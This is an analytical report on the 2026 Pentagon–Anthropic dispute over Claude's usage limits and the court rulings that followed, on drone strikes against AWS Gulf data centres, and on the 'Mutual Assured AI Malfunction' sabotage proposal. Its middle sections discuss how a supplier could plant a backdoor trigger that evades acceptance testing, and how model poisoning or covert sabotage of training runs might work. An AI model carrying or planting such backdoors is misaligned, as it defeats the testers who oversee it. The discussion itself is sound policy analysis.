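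Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft contract language for three months. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". But he added that the Pentagon had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

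Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and Trump announced his ban the next afternoon. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both men allowed up to six months for the changeover. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page risk memo by Michael. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

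### What each side argues

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and commanders, bound by law, decide how American forces fight, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. A supplier's rules can also be unclear. Anthropic's terms, for example, prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare". If an officer approved targets from a machine-made list in a few seconds each, a commander might learn only during an attack that Anthropic considered this autonomous. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a product that is critical to a mission.

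Michael makes a more practical argument. In November he told CNBC that most of the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they are not allowed to use for that work is a supply chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record. He may have meant the ones that Anthropic had offered to drop.

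Anthropic's argument is mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring only that surveillance be "lawful" would be a weak safeguard. It also claimed an ordinary commercial right to choose what it sells. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

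The reliability argument is hard to dismiss, because a developer has usually seen more of its model's errors than a customer has. But the military could reasonably reply that it should test reliability itself and decide when a weapon is ready. The surveillance argument doesn't depend on tests in the same way, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier.

Neither limit seems to have applied to the use of the Maven Smart System in Iran, where officials say people approved every target. The dispute was therefore mostly about possible future uses.

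### The claim that Anthropic wanted a veto

Hegseth wrote on 27 February that Anthropic's "true objective" was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and some press accounts repeated the word "veto". Anthropic's statement from the day before contradicts him. In it, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

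A contract that excludes two kinds of use in advance does not give the company a veto in the ordinary sense, because nobody there has to approve each operation. Anthropic also could not have enforced the limits technically, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

Two incidents give the word a little more support. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, Anthropic would have had a say in those cases, but only because it was offering to relax a ban. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The record does not show what concerned the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company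 did not object to that use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
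| Does the law require a hostile supplier? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful |

The Title 10 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that asking questions and insisting on contract terms do not make a company an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

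The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach".

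The majority decided that the law in its case required only a reasonable concern about risk, whatever the supplier's intentions. According to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. If that operation is the one Michael described, the majority read the incident much less favourably to Anthropic than Lin did. Henderson dissented, arguing that this law also requires malicious intent.

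The refusals are weak evidence about military use because they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one built for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusals do show, however, that a model can decline a task without anyone at the company intervening at the time.

The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any supplier, because every language model is somewhat unpredictable and most can refuse a request. Seventeen former national security officials warned that the ruling would let the government punish "any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also feared that developers would stop building in safeguards the Pentagon might dislike.

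Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban, but the second designation still lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and those of its suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed this on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. No decision appears to have been reported by early December.

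### Whether a supplier can switch off a deployed model

In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The court record does not support this. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot open, change or shut down the model, or read users' prompts. The military version has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

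The government later dropped the claim. In a court filing, it said real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version.

A supplier can still cause problems for a military customer by declining to provide the next version. The old model would keep running, but it would fall behind as other models improved and enemies learned its weaknesses. Project Maven had already lost Google this way, and then the company that took over Google's algorithms.

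### Who tests a new version

Anthropic cannot send out small corrections to Claude, so each new version completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test each new version before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those from earlier models and from people. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

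Lin thought the government had not explained why such tests would miss a harmful change. The Pentagon's worry that they could miss one is better founded than its case against Anthropic. If a backdoor's trigger phrase turned up by chance in one prompt in 10,000, testers who tried 5,000 prompts would have only about a 39 per cent chance of using it at least once. The TrojAI programme found that scanning a very large model gives little assurance either.

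But any supplier could hide a backdoor, and so could a disloyal employee or someone who broke into the training computers. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, but said that the difference was trust. In his memo, Michael attributed the loss of trust largely to the company's behaviour in negotiations and in the press, which is poor evidence that it would sabotage a model. If Anthropic is excluded, the tests of every model that replaces Claude will still have the same weakness.

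### How long the replacement took

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said the move away from Anthropic was about 90 per cent complete and would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the work on Maven had been finished "months ago". Asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said it did not for "war activities" or for its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

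Moving a new model onto a server may take hours. Engineers spend the rest of the time on the systems connected to it, checking that the model reads search results properly, cites the right reports, keeps an informant's doubts in summaries and uses other software without mistakes. They also need to find out which requests it refuses.

Two models with the same overall score can make very different errors. Suppose staff test Claude and its replacement on 1,000 old questions with known answers, and each gets 970 right. If only five of the 30 errors are the same, the new model makes 25 errors that Claude did not. Analysts who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn where the new model does.

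No public account shows what the Pentagon retested. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster". These are opinions about convenience from an official who was defending the change in court, and neither measures accuracy.

Michael named only ChatGPT and Grok as replacements in Maven. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. The agreements do not show whether staff are using a given company's models, or what they are using them for.

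### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has withdrawn services from a military customer during a war, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic would. In August 2025 The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September, during the war in Gaza, the company cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

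Microsoft could do this because the services ran in its own data centres. Anthropic had no such access to Claude on classified networks. The cloud company that hosts a model may therefore be a greater risk in wartime than the company that trained it, although a contract for a classified network could limit what the host is allowed to do.

The case also shows that a supplier may know little about how its technology is used. Microsoft learned of the surveillance from journalists, and said it had not read its customer's files during its review. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. The withdrawal probably caused some disruption, but it is weak evidence that a supplier can stop a determined army from using a technology.

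In the American dispute, the government, which was the customer, ended the relationship. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful while the agencies phased out Claude.

An allied army also faces a risk from the supplier's government. Harris and Cho report that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them 18 days later. A foreign force that relied on either model could have lost access to it even if it had no dispute with Anthropic.

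### One supplier or several

Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, regardless of who was right in the dispute. He is right that a second supplier reduces the risk of losing access. If each supplier had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of becoming unavailable in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three of three suppliers would be about one in 8,000. But each supplier also adds a training pipeline that could produce a corrupted model. If each had a 2 per cent chance of delivering one, the chance of receiving at least one would rise from 2 per cent with one supplier to about 6 per cent with three.

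The benefit also depends on how staff use the models. A spare model helps only if engineers have already connected and tested it. Three models in the same company's data centre could fail together. If one office uses ChatGPT and another uses Grok, each still depends on a single supplier unless it can switch.

A government-held copy would deal with withdrawal more directly. The contract would give the Pentagon the right to keep running a model after its relationship with the supplier ended, and to have other engineers maintain it. Claude on classified networks was technically close to this already, since Anthropic could not access it. The copy would still go out of date, and the government would have to guard the weights against theft by foreign spies. Companies may also refuse to hand over their best models on such terms.

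Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so no supplier can withdraw it. But an enemy can download it too, and privately test planted text or misleading reports on it. An army that relied on such a model would also have to trust training data it had not chosen, and no supplier would be obliged to fix faults.

Contract terms are cheaper than any of these. A supplier could promise a year's notice before ending its service, or agree not to withdraw during a war. The Pentagon could agree to specific limits on use. OpenAI says its contracts with the department already rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two seem close to the limits that led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic,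 but the wording may differ in ways that matter, such as whether the company or the government decides what counts as surveillance. Amodei reportedly told his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

Limits on use are also hard to enforce on a classified network, where the supplier cannot see how its model is used. An inspector with the right clearance could check the logs and report breaches to Congress, without giving the company any say over operations. This would be slower than letting the supplier shut off the model, and it would depend on an inspector whom the Pentagon could not easily dismiss.

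The most useful arrangement for targeting is probably two models from separate suppliers, both tested on the same saved questions, with a notice period in each contract. This would cost more than a single supplier, and staff would have to repeat the tests for every new version. But an office could then change models in days if one supplier left or one model began to make mistakes.

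## Attacks on data centres in the Gulf, and proposals to sabotage AI training

Having a second supplier doesn't help if both suppliers' models run in the same data centre and it burns down. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war, drones began hitting data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS rents the computers in them to banks, delivery companies, governments and others.

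### What the drones hit, and what stopped working

The best record of the damage is the notices that AWS (2026) posted for its customers. AWS groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are physically separated but within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

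| Date in 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Objects hit one zone at about 4.30 p.m. local time and start a fire. The fire brigade cuts the power. | No reported damage |
| 2 March | A second zone loses power some 17 hours after the first hit. | One zone loses power at almost the same time. |
| April | Two of the three zones are still badly impaired. | A second zone fails, and the whole region becomes unavailable. |
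| 30 April | AWS expects repairs to take several months. | AWS expects repairs to take several months. |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data stored only in the first zone. | AWS gives up on all data stored only in this region. |

Drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another came down near one in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires did further damage in some buildings. AWS at first mentioned only a power problem and "objects", and took about a day and a half to confirm that the objects were drones.

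AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and in the UAE it did, but it began to fail when the second zone lost power. The third zone kept running, but for a time customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region. Databases and the website through which customers control their servers also failed. The affected services included Bedrock, which offers language models from several companies, and SageMaker, which customers use to train and run their own models. Both were still on AWS's list of disrupted services in mid-November.

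Customers who kept copies of their data elsewhere did much better. MongoDB, a database company that rents servers from AWS, told customers on 2 March in its log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that those with copies in other regions might notice little or nothing. By 1 April, databases in Bahrain had stopped working and their owners could no longer move them. AWS had been urging customers to leave since the first damage, and most left in time.

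Published figures for the length of the outage may be unreliable. *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), from the automated outage monitor Pingoru, lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, but AWS described the region as unavailable nine days later. MongoDB also marked its incident "resolved" in September but said the problem continued.

### What Iran claimed

*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Iran's Fars news agency gave a slightly different reason, saying the attack in Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) quotes the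 Fars statement and adds that AWS declined to comment on it.

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March (Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*). At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. It did not name the company, but a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon's site was damaged (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). On 2 April the Guards said they had "destroyed" Amazon's centre there (Xinhua, 2026, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*). That may be an exaggeration, but AWS later confirmed that it lost a second zone in Bahrain that month.

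Two claims from July have much less support. Iran and the United States were fighting again, and on 21 July the Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). Three days later they said they had destroyed an Amazon "intelligence data centre" there (NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain*). Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented when these reports appeared. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been out of service for over three months, and AWS's September notice mentions only the damage of March and April.

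Iranian officials made new threats in October. Mohsen Rezaei, a senior security official, warned that data centres, AI facilities and communication cables in the region could be attacked if war resumed, according to UA.News. Báo Mới's *Hạ tầng số hơn 2.000 tỷ USD của Mỹ* reports that he said Tehran had not chosen particular sites. The speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone who gives "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) quotes him and notes that in March the Guards published a list of 18 companies as possible targets.

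Reuters described the March strikes as the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company, and Nation Thailand repeats this claim. Fortune goes too far in describing them as probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in a war, because Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre.

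### Whether military work ran there

No public evidence shows that the damaged buildings were used for military work. Fortune reports that the American military uses AWS, including to run Claude for some intelligence functions. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* specifies that this is the unclassified version of Claude. Neither account places this work in Bahrain or the UAE, and the military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected it.

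Both Gulf regions are commercial. Amazon runs separate regions for secret American data, with their own buildings, networks and cleared staff. A strike on a commercial region should therefore leave a classified system such as the Maven Smart System running, although it could interrupt unclassified work such as planning fuel deliveries.

A bank that loses its servers in Dubai can rent others in Frankfurt the same day, but classified work can move only to another site approved to hold secrets, and there are few of these. The Iran campaign reportedly used all the classified computing available. This suggests that the Pentagon would have had little spare capacity if it had lost a classified site, though the total amount does not appear to be public.

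Suppose three classified sites can each answer 100 requests a second. If staff send 200 requests a second, the network can lose one site and still answer them all. At 300, losing one site means a third of the requests have to wait, and someone has to decide which ones are least important.

### Why training can wait and running a model can't

Training a large model can take months, but engineers regularly save a copy of the weights so that they can restart after a fault. If a run stops on day 40 and the last copy is three hours old, they lose three hours of work plus the time it takes to find other computers. If the only copy was destroyed with the building, they lose all 40 days. Even a long delay seldom matters to an officer on shift that day, but it matters weeks later, when the enemy has changed its camouflage and the updated model hasn't arrived.

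Producing an answer with a finished model takes far less computing than training the model, but staff need the answer immediately. American forces struck about 105 dynamic targets a day in Iran, so a six-hour outage would have affected about 26 of them. Forces would still have struck at least some of these, because staff could have gone back to separate screens and telephones, though they would probably have worked more slowly and had less time for each check.

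The loss of data may be the worst effect of an attack. A military can buy new computers, but it may never recover labelled images, target folders and logs that it kept in only one place. AWS's customers in Bahrain had about a month after the first zone was lost to copy their data before the second was lost too, but a military might not get such a warning.

### When a shared data centre is a lawful target

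The warehouse in the port town was a military objective under the test in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. An object meets the test if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran has not ratified the treaty either, but most lawyers regard the test as binding on every state.

A data centre that runs a targeting model for an army would probably meet the first part even if most of its customers are banks. The *Tallinn Manual*, legal experts' influential study of how the law applies to cyber operations, treats computer infrastructure with both civilian and military users as a military objective. Other lawyers object that a large campus consists of many buildings. If an army rents a few racks in one hall and the attacker can hit that hall alone, the rest of the campus should arguably keep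 its protection.

Governments also disagree about how closely a target must be linked to the fighting. The Pentagon's law of war manual permits attacks on objects that help an enemy sustain its war, which could include a major source of revenue. Most other governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross reject this view. It would make it easier for Iran to justify attacking an American cloud company that handled no military work.

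The second part of the test is harder for an attacker to meet. If the army's work moves to another region within minutes, destroying the building brings little advantage, so good backups weaken the legal case for an attack. The attacker could answer that the advantage comes from hitting several sites in a row. But Amazon's Bahrain region was already out of service in July, so it is hard to see what advantage remained unless Iran had evidence of some other military use.

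An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate, and lawyers disagree about which losses count. Deaths and injuries in the building clearly do. Many lawyers would also count patients who foreseeably die because a hospital cannot open its records. It is less certain that lost bank records count, because most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that data is not an "object" in the legal sense. On that view, permanently erasing a million people's records might not count as a loss in itself, which seems hard to defend.

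Iran's published reasons fit the law poorly. If the strike in Bahrain was meant "to identify the role" of the data centre, Iran failed in its duty to verify a target before attacking it. But a news agency's wording may not reflect what Iranian planners knew. The October threat also went well beyond what Article 52 allows, because lending money or leasing land to an AI company does not make a bank or a landowner a military objective.

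Defending states also have a duty, under Article 58, to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. A military that runs targeting software among the servers of hospitals and banks exposes those institutions to attack, and they probably don't know the software is there.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Iran was already at war when it attacked data centres. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had proposed that great powers use the threat of such attacks in peacetime. Their proposal concerned superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task.

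*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence will disable the project, because it cannot safely wait. The rival could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone's survival at risk. If every government expects such sabotage, none gains by racing ahead. The three authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

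*Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises the proposed escalation as covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes. Each step is harder to deny than the one before and more likely to provoke retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a broader version of the idea, with examples such as cyberattacks, poisoning a model, and in extreme cases destroying data centres or the factories and suppliers that provide AI chips.

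*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the scheme is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Seeing enough may be difficult, because satellites can find a large data centre but the same chips can train a dangerous model or recommend films. If two of 50 large data centres housed the feared project, and a spy service correctly flagged 90 per cent of such sites but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, it would on average flag 1.8 of the right sites and 4.8 of the wrong ones. About 73 per cent of the flagged sites would then be ordinary data centres.

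Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest AI-assisted inspections as one way to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones. They could also reply that a project of this size employs thousands of people and uses as much electricity as a city, so a capable spy service has many ways to spy on it. That is plausible today, but it would be less plausible if developers could reach the same result with far fewer chips.

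A developer can also divide the work between many sites and keep saved copies of the weights at all of them. Destroying one site then delays the project only until it restarts elsewhere. If restarting takes three weeks, the attacker must strike again every few weeks, and each strike risks war. Covert sabotage could achieve more, because engineers may spend months on a corrupted run before they notice. Better computer security would make such sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be "a dangerously unstable situation". On this view, protecting model weights may conflict with keeping deterrence stable.

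The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of war. A government that loses a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars may retaliate by bombing. MAIM also requires a state to be willing to attack first, on uncertain intelligence, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence only requires a willingness to retaliate after an attack.

The authors' main answer is that they are largely describing what states will do anyway. They think no superpower would let a rival gain a decisive lead without responding, and that an open American race to superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation. They treat physical strikes as a last resort, and recommend building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes the alternative is a peaceful race. But even if states are likely to threaten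 sabotage, those threats may not keep the peace.

The Gulf attacks support one part of the argument, since a few drones put commercial data centres out of action for more than eight months. They are weak evidence about the rest, because Iran was retaliating in a war and was not trying to stop a training run. The attacks also did not deter builders much. EnterpriseAM reports that work has generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf, although insurance costs have risen sharply. But investors may expect the fighting to end, and a government that feared a direct attack by a superpower might be more cautious.

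### What protects a military's computing

Keeping a copy of the data in another region is the cheapest protection, and in Bahrain, whether customers recovered depended on whether they had one. Ukraine moved much of its government data to data centres abroad in 2022 to protect it. The distance adds little delay, about 25 milliseconds each way for 5,000 kilometres of fibre, but the cables between regions then become the weak point. UA.News cites an estimate that cables under the Red Sea account for over 90 per cent of data capacity between Europe and Asia. Ships or saboteurs have cut several of them since 2024.

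Copies of data are no use without computers to process them. If a military spreads its work evenly over *n* sites and wants to keep all of it going after losing *k* of them, it has to buy *n* / (*n* − *k*) times the computing capacity the work requires.

| Sites | To survive the loss of one | To survive the loss of two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 6 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 1.09 times | 1.2 times |

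Two AWS zones in the UAE went down within a day, so a three-zone system with enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one would still have failed. Spreading the same computing over more sites makes spare capacity much cheaper, but each classified site needs its own guards, power and cleared staff. The sites also have to be far enough apart that one wave of drones can't reach them all, and AWS's zones were too close together. The UAE is now considering spreading out a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, according to a Reuters report that EnterpriseAM cites.

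Hardening is more doubtful. AP points out that the fences, guards and cameras at data centres are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that the UAE is considering underground sites. Concrete would protect the servers, but Andreas Krieg of King's College London told Al Jazeera that an attacker doesn't need to destroy them, because a data centre also depends on power, cooling and communications. A bunker containing gigawatts of computers would still have to get rid of the heat, and the cooling equipment is hard to bury. Hardening probably makes most sense for a small classified site with its own generators.

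Small models offer a different kind of protection because they don't need a data centre. A 200-megabyte detector can run on a laptop or a drone. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes if engineers compress each weight to four bits, which is small enough for a single powerful computer in a vehicle. It would contain less information than the largest models and could search only the reports stored with it, and an enemy who captured the vehicle would also have the model. It could still summarise the last day's reports after the link to headquarters failed, though staff would have to practise with it beforehand.
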